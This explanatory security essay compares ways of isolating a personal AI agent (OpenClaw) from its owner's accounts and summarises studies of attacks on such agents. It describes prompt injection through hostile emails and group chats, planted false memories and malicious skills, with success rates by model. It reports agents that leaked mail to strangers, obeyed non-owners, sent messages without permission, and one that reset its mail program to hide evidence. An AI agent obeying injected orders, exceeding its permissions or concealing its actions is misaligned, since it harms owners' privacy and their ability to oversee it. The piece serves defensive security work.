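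Replacing a cryptocurrency wallet is quick, but it doesn't protect the money in the old one. A seed phrase is a list of words, usually 12 or 24, from which wallet software calculates all the keys to the owner's funds. If the phrase is stolen, the owner can create a new wallet in minutes, but no company can cancel the old phrase, so the owner has to move the money before the thief takes it. A thief with a program watching for seed phrases will usually be faster, and there is normally no bank to reverse a completed transfer. In the terms of the formula, c(v) is very small and h(v) is everything in the wallet.

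An agent should therefore never hold the seed phrase to the owner's savings. If it must pay in cryptocurrency, the owner can create a separate wallet for it and put in only what they can afford to lose.

### Losing an account to suspension

A service can also close the owner's account because of something the agent did. WhatsApp's terms forbid unauthorised automated use, and OpenClaw connects to personal accounts through Baileys, an unofficial library. If WhatsApp bans the account, the owner keeps the phone number but can no longer use it on WhatsApp and loses any groups that exist only there. It is hard to say how often this happens to owners of personal agents. An agent that answers a few chats a day probably attracts less attention than one a hijacker uses to send spam.

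Telegram has an official bot interface and explicitly welcomes AI agents that follow its rules. The example owner's bot has its own account, so a ban on the bot would most likely not affect the owner's personal chats.

A suspended Google account would be far worse. Without Gmail, the owner can't get Slack's sign-in code, though they can still open GitHub with its password and the authenticator app. The arrow from Gmail to Slack in the access graph therefore shows how the owner could be locked out as well as how a thief could get in. Registering a second mailbox at a different company for recovery at the most important services would prevent the lockout, but it would also give a thief another way in.

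### Accounts made for the agent

The most effective response to all of this is to give the agent accounts that the owner can afford to lose. *Identity and Account Separation*, part of a guide to setting up OpenClaw securely, takes the strictest position. The assistant gets its own email, calendar and GitHub accounts and never uses a human's password, token or session. The owner can then delete the agent's whole identity without touching their own. For the example owner, the change would look like this:

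| Service | What the agent gets | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Its own mailbox, to which Gmail forwards mail from chosen senders | Searches of old mail, and help with mail from anyone new |
| WhatsApp | No access, or an account with its own number | Help with personal chats, and messages sent in the owner's name |
| Telegram | The same bot as before | Nothing |
| Slack | A bot token for two channels | Help with private messages and other channels |
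| GitHub | Its own account, with access to two projects | Changes that go in without review |
| Model provider | Its own key with a spending cap | An agent that keeps working after the cap is reached |

The forwarding rule should name the senders whose mail the agent may see, such as the dentist, an airline and the children's school. A rule that forwards everything except password resets would eventually let a reset email through, because services word them differently. With a list of permitted senders, the agent is no longer connected to the inbox that receives the owner's sign-in codes. In the graph, T disappears, the inbox's score rises from 1 to 2, and Slack's score rises with it. A forwarded email can still contain hostile instructions, but a hijacked agent can steal much less.

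The guide claims that someone who breaks into the assistant's email can't also get into its GitHub account. That is true only if GitHub also requires something the agent doesn't have. If a password reset through the agent's mailbox is enough, whoever controls the mailbox can take over the GitHub account too. Keeping backup codes offline and out of the assistant's reach, as the guide advises, helps prevent this. The guide also recommends passkeys, which are login keys that stay on a device and can't be typed into a fake page. A passkey protects the login, but an attacker can still steal the cookie that the website issues afterwards.

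Kilo's *How I Claw* describes the arrangement in practice. Its author first installed OpenClaw on a Mac mini with access to everything, then moved it to a rented server and gave it GitHub and GitLab accounts under the name ScuttleBot. The agent proposes a change, automatic tests run, and the author comments and decides whether to accept it. The author says this preserves most of an agent's value without handing over "the keys to your life". Kilo sells hosted OpenClaw. Most of the work described is on a website and the agent's own files, which suits a separate account unusually well because code platforms already let one person propose a change and another accept it.

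Private correspondence has no such system. If Maya gets a message from an unknown number and the sender claims to be a friend's assistant, it looks like a scam, and she would be right to ignore it. The agent's own accounts also need some upkeep. Many services require a phone number to open an account, so the agent may need a prepaid SIM card. If the owner lets the number lapse, the phone company can give it to a stranger, who could then try to reset the agent's accounts.

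Some tasks still require the owner's real identity. A bank, a tax office or a doctor will deal only with the owner, and a contract needs the owner's signature. *Identity and Account Separation* has the assistant prepare such work and leaves the final step to the human, including payments and changes to protected code. The same division would work for Maya. The agent drafts the message on Telegram, and the owner copies it into WhatsApp and sends it. This takes perhaps half a minute per message, which is acceptable for a few messages a day but too much work for someone who wanted an agent to handle them all.

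Searching old mail is harder to divide up. The owner could search it personally, or give the agent read-only access for the task and cancel it afterwards. Temporary access still exposes the whole mailbox, but for an hour instead of all year, and the owner can choose an hour when the agent isn't reading anything from strangers.

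## How the designs compare on the same four failures

Giving the agent its own mailbox limits what a hostile email can do. It doesn't stop a malicious skill on the owner's laptop, which can copy the browser's saved login to the main Gmail account. Each design protects well against some failures and poorly against others, so it helps to run all four failures through the same five set-ups:

- **Laptop:** OpenClaw with its default settings, running as the owner's user.
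- **Own machine:** the same software and accounts on another computer, with no shared folders or synced accounts.
- **Sandboxed commands:** the gateway stays on the laptop under the owner's user, and commands run in a container with no network and one mounted folder.
- **Separate channels and broker:** each adapter has its own process and operating-system user, a broker holds the account keys, and skills run either in a container or as separate tool servers.
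- **Separate agents:** three agents handle mail, Slack and code. Each has its own user account on the laptop, gateway, memory, service accounts and Telegram bot. The mail agent's mailbox receives only mail forwarded from chosen senders, and no agent has WhatsApp.

In the table, "six accounts" means Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, GitHub and the model provider. "With keys" means the attacker can copy the credentials and keep using them elsewhere. For Failure D, the thief copies everything the agent software has stored but nothing else on the computer.

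| Design | A. Hostile email | B. Exploited Telegram adapter | C. Malicious skill | D. Stolen files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Laptop and six accounts, with keys | Laptop and six accounts, with keys | Laptop and six accounts, with keys | Keys to six accounts, transcripts |
| Own machine | Six accounts, with keys | Six accounts, with keys | Six accounts, with keys | Keys to six accounts, transcripts |
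| Sandboxed commands | Use of six accounts, mounted folder | Laptop and six accounts, with keys | Script: mounted folder. Plugin: laptop and six accounts, with keys | Keys to six accounts, transcripts |
| Separate channels and broker | Whatever the broker allows in six accounts, mounted folder | Telegram bot with its key, and whatever the agent does on forged orders | Mounted folder, or one tool server's key | Transcripts, and the keys if the vault can be unlocked from the same copy |
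| Separate agents | The mail agent's accounts, with keys | One agent's accounts, with keys | One agent's accounts, with keys | Keys to the agents' own accounts, their transcripts |

### Why some cells look wrong

Sandboxing commands protects most of the laptop from a hostile email but none of it from an exploited Telegram adapter, because the adapter runs inside the gateway, outside the sandbox. Running the agent on its own machine protects the laptop better from an exploited adapter, even though the agent's parts aren't isolated from each other, because the adapter isn't running on the laptop.

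The same row has two entries for a malicious skill because its scripts run in the container but its plugin loads into the gateway. A script's output can also mislead the model, which would give the attacker use of the six accounts, as in Failure A.

With separate channels, the damage from forged orders depends mostly on whether the owner approves serious actions somewhere other than Telegram.

Separate agents give less protection against an exploited adapter than they appear to, because all three run the same adapter code. An attacker who knows the bug can use it against each bot they can find. Running different software for each agent would make this harder, but the owner would have three programs to learn and update.

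The first three designs perform the same when files are stolen, because neither a second computer nor a container encrypts anything. Dividing the work among agents doesn't protect the files either if the thief has a backup of all three agents. The owner is better off only because the stolen keys open accounts made for the agents and the transcripts contain less private mail.

### Replacement hours for two cells

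Suppose a malicious skill runs on the laptop. Using the illustrative hours assumed earlier, the owner spends half an hour replacing the model key and Telegram token, an hour and a half on Slack, GitHub and Gmail, an hour on WhatsApp, and three hours on the passwords saved in the browser:

0.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 3 = 6 hours

If the same skill reaches only the mail agent, the owner replaces one Telegram token, one model key and one mail login:

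0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 hour

The gap widens if the attacker permanently locks the owner out of the mailbox. Losing the main Gmail address adds 30 hours, for a total of 36. If the mail agent's address is lost, the owner opens another mailbox and changes a forwarding rule.

These hours don't include the immediate harm. In the sandboxed design, a hostile email can make the agent forward ten years of private mail even if the owner has nothing to replace afterward.

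### How the likely failure changes the ranking

Suppose the owner has time for only one change, either moving the agent to its own machine or giving it narrow accounts while leaving it on the laptop. Let X be the loss if an attacker reaches the laptop, and Y the further loss if the attacker reaches the owner's main accounts. Let pₛ be the probability of a malicious skill over some period, and pₑ the probability of a hostile email that works. Assume for now that a hijacked model can't run commands on the laptop, and that the narrow accounts contain nothing worth stealing. Then:

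Own machine, same accounts: expected loss = (pₛ + pₑ) × Y

Narrow accounts, same laptop: expected loss = pₛ × (X + Y)

The second line includes Y because a skill on the laptop can take the owner's main accounts from the browser. Moving the agent is the better choice when

pₛ × X > pₑ × Y

If losing the main accounts would be three times as bad as losing the laptop's contents, moving the agent is worth more only if a malicious skill is more than three times as likely as a successful hostile email. Moving the agent first therefore makes sense for someone who tries many skills and connects little mail. Someone who installs no skills but lets the agent read a busy inbox is better off first restricting the accounts and what email content can influence.

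The assumption about commands is false with OpenClaw's defaults. A hostile email can lead the model to run a command on the laptop, and that command can copy the same browser login that a malicious skill could. Narrow accounts then offer little protection against either failure, so an owner who wants to rely on them should sandbox the agent's commands or run the agent under another user account.

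### What owners and developers report

Nobody has measured pₛ or pₑ, but public complaints give some idea of what goes wrong. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on posts from 13 Reddit forums and issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models picked 1,218 candidates from more than 25,000 Reddit posts written between January and July 2026, and the researchers read those and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related.

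The study assigned each report one or more labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws, for a total of 521 labels in eight categories. The last column below is a rough match to the four failures and isn't part of the study.

| Category | Labels | Share | Nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: weak logins, excessive permissions | 184 | 35.3% | None of the four |
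| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% | Partly D |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | A, and input bugs as in B |
| Execution of untrusted code | 61 | 11.7% | C |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Partly D |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | None of the four |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | None of the four |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | None of the four |

Almost half the labels fall outside the four failures. Many concern agents that did more than their owners intended or gateways left open to strangers. One owner reported that after they connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A spending cap on the model key would have limited that loss in any of the five designs.

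The counts can't supply the missing probabilities, because one report can carry several labels and Akhond and colleagues treat the reports as concerns, not confirmed break-ins. People are also more likely to post about damage they can see. An owner will notice a large bill but may never learn that someone copied their mailbox, so the figures probably understate unnoticed theft.

The researchers also collected 543 mitigations suggested in Reddit comments, which show what users recommend to one another but not whether it works. Limiting access was the most common suggestion, at 27%, and included advice to give the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes. Isolation made up 17%, monitoring 14%, and checks on skills and plugins 12%. Credential management, human approval and network restrictions made up 10% each.

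Malicious skills are hard to count, even with specialised tools. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study that used three scanners on 67,453 skill submissions to ClawHub. For more than 80% of the flagged skills, two scanners found nothing wrong, and all three flagged 0.69%. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things, but a clean result from one of them is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

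### Attacks on agents with real accounts

Several groups have attacked complete agents, and their results show that a separate machine does little to protect the accounts connected to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the researchers reached them through Discord and email. Some agents used Kimi K2.5 and others used Claude Opus 4.6.

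One Kimi agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Another Kimi agent, which managed a fictional owner's mailbox, refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email but then supplied the whole email, including the number and bank details. The Claude agents carried out most of the file and command requests from people who were not their owners. These are individual cases, not failure rates, but none required escaping the virtual machine.

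One agent damaged its own set-up by resetting its local email program after a stranger asked it to keep a secret. It was trying to remove the evidence, but the message was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to set up the program again. The agent had its own email account, so the owner's personal correspondence wasn't at risk.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured attack success rates in May 2026. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The goals of their 169 attacks included forwarding a summary of the inbox, turning off the firewall and transferring money. They counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its goal.

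A month earlier, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a Mac mini connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. It compared ordinary harmful requests with the same kinds of request made after the agent had been given a false memory, such as an invented business habit that made an unauthorised refund look routine.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The email and group-chat columns come from the rented server, and the two memory columns from the Mac mini.

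| Model | Hostile email | Group chat | Clean memory | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 100 | 10.0 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 100 | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | Not tested | 25.0 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 26.7 | 89.2 |

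The choice of model changed the success rate of hostile emails tenfold but made no difference to attacks in group chats. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which passed group messages to the model as user messages and emails as tool output. Even someone who had never paired with the agent could give it orders by mentioning it in the group. Running each channel in a separate process wouldn't have helped, because the adapters were delivering the messages as designed. An agent without the Gmail tool or the wallet would have had much less to misuse.

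The false memories raised attack success rates for every model tested, which supports keeping memory separate. However, the testers planted them by prompting the agent directly. A stranger who can't prompt the agent directly would first have to get the text in through an email or a shared channel, so the figures overstate the risk from such a stranger. All of the models are also out of date, and newer ones may resist better.

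### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

No one appears to have published a test of these five designs against the same attacks with the same model, or any attack test of an agent with separate channel processes.

The June 2026 evaluation by Niu and colleagues comes closest to comparing the designs on the same failures. They ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, the hardened variant, using the same five models on each. They planted marked credentials in the agent's workspace, then searched for them in nine kinds of output, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. Other tests checked whether a false memory survived a restart or whether a hostile document changed what the agent did.

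On average across the five models, 53.5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. The tested version of NemoClaw ran its gateway and its tools as different users, but this separation made almost no difference. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 69.7% on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw.

The result shows that isolation does little to protect secrets placed inside the agent's environment. A separate machine still helps keep an attack from reaching the owner's laptop, but the tests did not measure this. On every platform, they ran inside a container with the credentials already in the workspace, so the attacks never had to leave the agent's environment.

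SeClaw's individual protections varied much more in their apparent effect. Attacks that context isolation was meant to stop succeeded 14 percentage points less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. For attacks that memory checks were meant to stop, the difference was only one point. SeClaw also differed from OpenClaw in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of each protection. Malicious plugins never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills, but this means users can't use legitimate ones either.

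Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested six products in the OpenClaw family in April 2026 with 205 cases. Overall success rates ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw. The products mostly used different models, so the ranking says little about their designs, but OpenClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw were both tested with Kimi K2.5:

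| Attack step | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to other computers | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Obtaining outside tools and resources | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Finding credentials | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Sending data out | 20.0% | 0% |

KimiClaw did much worse on the first two steps and better on the others. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that its deeper links between tools and looser runtime controls explain the difference in how attacks spread between computers. The comparison shows that the software around a model matters, but it doesn't show which boundary would have stopped an attack.

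*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system, unrelated to SeClaw, that controls both what an agent may see and what it may do. When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted program stores the original and gives the model a short summary and a reference number. To send the invoice, the model proposes a recipient, and another trusted program sends it only if the request exactly matches the one approved under the rules.

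With gpt-4o-mini, an old model, and no defence, sensitive data leaked in 94% of test cases. Faramesh, a defence that checks actions, left that rate unchanged even though it blocked every attack in another set of tests. SecureClaw blocked the same attacks and reduced the leak rate to 3%. A check on outgoing actions comes too late to keep private data out of the agent's memory and its messages to other agents. These results support controlling the flow of information as well as each account's permissions, although they may not carry over to current models.

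This evidence has gaps for several reasons. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that most existing defences either isolate the agent or check its supply of skills, while fewer address identity and privilege. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that none of the agents it examined deliberately isolated tools that share a model's input from one another, so there was little to compare. Many benchmarks also clear the agent's context between tasks. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that this erases the leaks between sessions that separate memories are meant to prevent.

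### What each design costs to run

More separation usually takes more work to set up. Shapira and colleagues encouraged each agent to open its own email account, which took a lot of human help. They installed missing software by hand and sometimes needed a coding agent to repair the set-up, even though they were AI researchers configuring one mailbox per agent. The example owner's three agents need three sets of accounts, and a non-specialist may give up or reuse the main mailbox to save time.

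Zheng and colleagues try to make this easier with a guide for non-technical owners and a skill that applies key security settings automatically. The skill could prevent many mistakes, but the owner has to trust one more add-on with the agent's configuration.

Separate agents also can't do tasks that require combining their information. The mail agent can read Jonas's invitation but can't tell Maya about it on WhatsApp, so the owner has to copy the message across. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in 265 workplace scenarios where several people shared an AI system. Giving each person a separate agent and separate data reduced improper disclosures, largely because the agents shared less information of any kind, but the agents also did worse at the tasks. Every task had a solution that protected privacy, so better models might reduce this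 loss in performance. The scenarios involved accidental leaks among colleagues, not attacks on one owner.

SecureClaw's controls also made the agent fail more often on ordinary tasks. Without an attack, gpt-4o-mini succeeded 70% of the time unprotected and 61% with SecureClaw. For an owner who asks for ten things a day, that is roughly one more failure each day.

The burden of approvals depends on how many actions need them. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules for tool calls to OpenClaw. None of their attacks succeeded after that when the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex. During ordinary tasks, the rules sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person for approval and blocked one. At that rate, an agent that made 300 calls a day would interrupt its owner about three times, which most people could tolerate.

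That estimate is probably optimistic for the example owner. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources their own attacks targeted, and those rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. An owner who wants to approve every outgoing email and WhatsApp message will see many more requests and may start approving them without reading them.

Wang, Tu and colleagues instructed the agent to protect its memory and identity files and wait for the owner's consent before changing them, which left the agent to decide which changes needed approval. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the share of harmless updates that went through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model. The owner would have to approve nearly every harmless update, such as saving a new phone number.

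Finally, each boundary depends on more code. A broker can decrypt the keys it protects, container software can have bugs, and three gateways must each be updated. Zheng and colleagues cite tests of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17%, with sandbox escapes among the hardest attacks to stop. A second computer adds less specialised code than a broker or separate adapters, but it still needs updates. If the owner neglects them, the agent may be easier to break into than it was on the laptop.
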